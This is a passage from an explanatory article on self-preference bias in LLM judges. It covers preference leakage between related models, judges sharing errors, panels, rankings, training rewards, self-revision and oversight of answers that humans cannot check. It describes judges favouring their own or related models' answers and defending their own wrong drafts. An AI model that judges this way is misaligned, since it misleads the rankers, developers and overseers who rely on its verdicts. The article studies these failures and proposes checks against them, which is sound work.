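An obvious remedy is to use a judge that wrote neither answer. Such a judge cannot favor its own text, but it corrects other errors only if its mistakes differ from the original judge's. Suppose two judges each pick the wrong answer in 10% of comparisons. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong in only 1% of comparisons, and disagreement will reveal 90% of the first judge's mistakes. If the second judge shares half of the first one's errors, both will be wrong in 5%, and disagreement will reveal only half of the first judge's mistakes.

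Models from different companies can still share errors, because developers often train new models on text written by existing ones. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2026) found that judges favour "student" models trained on data generated by the judge itself, by a model that the judge inherits from or that inherits from the judge, or by another model in the same family. Li and colleagues consider this bias harder to detect than previously known ones. An evaluator may not know which models supplied a student's training data, so the student and the judge can appear unrelated.

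Training one model on another's answers could plausibly make the teacher favour its student when judging, and could separately lead the two to share factual errors. Kim and colleagues found that models from different companies also often choose the same wrong answer. An evaluator should therefore compare both judges' mistakes on questions with known answers before relying on a second judge.

Panels of judges help somewhat. In the rubric study, a majority vote of judges from five families reduced self-preference on IFEval and was at least as accurate as its individual members. The judges' accuracy contributed more to this than the variety of families did, so adding weak judges for diversity is unlikely to help much. Self-preference also fell when the researchers removed criteria the judges often disagreed on.

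This gives some support to the last recommendation of Wei-Lin Chen and colleagues, to direct human review to the cases where judges are most likely to fail. Disagreement among judges is a practical way to find such cases, but it cannot reveal an error that every judge makes, so reviewers should also check a random sample of unanimous verdicts.

### What follows for each use of LLM judges?

When judges rank models, a mistaken preference matters in proportion to how often it occurs, so the relevant figure is the product e × h. The effect on a single model can still be large. In the medical study, GPT-5.6 Sol ranked its own answers above 89.5% of the competing ones, for an average rank of 1.7 out of eight. The other seven judges gave the same answers an average rank of about 4.7. A ranking based on Sol alone would differ greatly from one that excluded it, whichever judges were right.

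A ranking should therefore exclude each model's verdicts on itself and on models known to be related to it, and report each judge's results separately, as Ansari and colleagues also advise. These steps do not remove preferences that the judges share. In the same study, an answer twice as long ranked 1.3 places higher on average. Where an answer key or a set of tests exists, using it makes more sense than asking a model to predict the result.

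A judge that supplies the reward in training can do more damage than its average error rate suggests. Suppose it treats 1/4 as the correct answer to a problem when the answer is 1/3. Whenever the model in training writes 1/3, it gets a lower reward than it would for 1/4. Training then makes the correct answer rarer, even if the model began with a fair chance of finding it. The rubric study predicts that self-preference will speed up such failures, but it did not include a training experiment. Developers can limit the risk by taking rewards from programs or answer keys where possible, and by regularly checking the trained model against a standard that isn't used in the reward.

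When a model revises its own work, HSPP matters more than the product, because revision is useful only when the first draft is wrong. If each of the two hypothetical judges from before compares its wrong draft with a correct alternative, the weaker one defends 40% of its mistakes and can correct up to 60%, while the stronger one defends 80% and can correct at most 20%. The stronger model still ends up with fewer errors (8% of questions against 12%), but it gains much less from reviewing itself. An outside check, such as running the code, is then more useful than another round of self-criticism. The risk is probably smaller for simple corrections, since Guey and Bougault found no sign that models defended drafts that broke easily checked rules.

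Oversight is the hardest case, because people may want a model to judge answers that they cannot check themselves. HSPP is defined using an answer key, and without one nobody can tell which of the judge's choices are harmful. If the stronger hypothetical judge gives 1,000 verdicts, about 80 will wrongly favour its own answer, and human reviewers cannot pick those out if the questions are too hard for them.

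Wei-Lin Chen and colleagues argue that results on easier, checkable questions can justify some trust in model judges on harder ones, because models that answer well also tend to judge well. But that correlation is an average over questions with known answers, and it may not hold on harder ones. They also found that when a capable judge's own answer is wrong, the judge is especially likely to prefer it. Overseers can estimate a judge's error rate by mixing in questions whose answers they know, but if those questions are easier than the real ones, the estimate will probably be too low.
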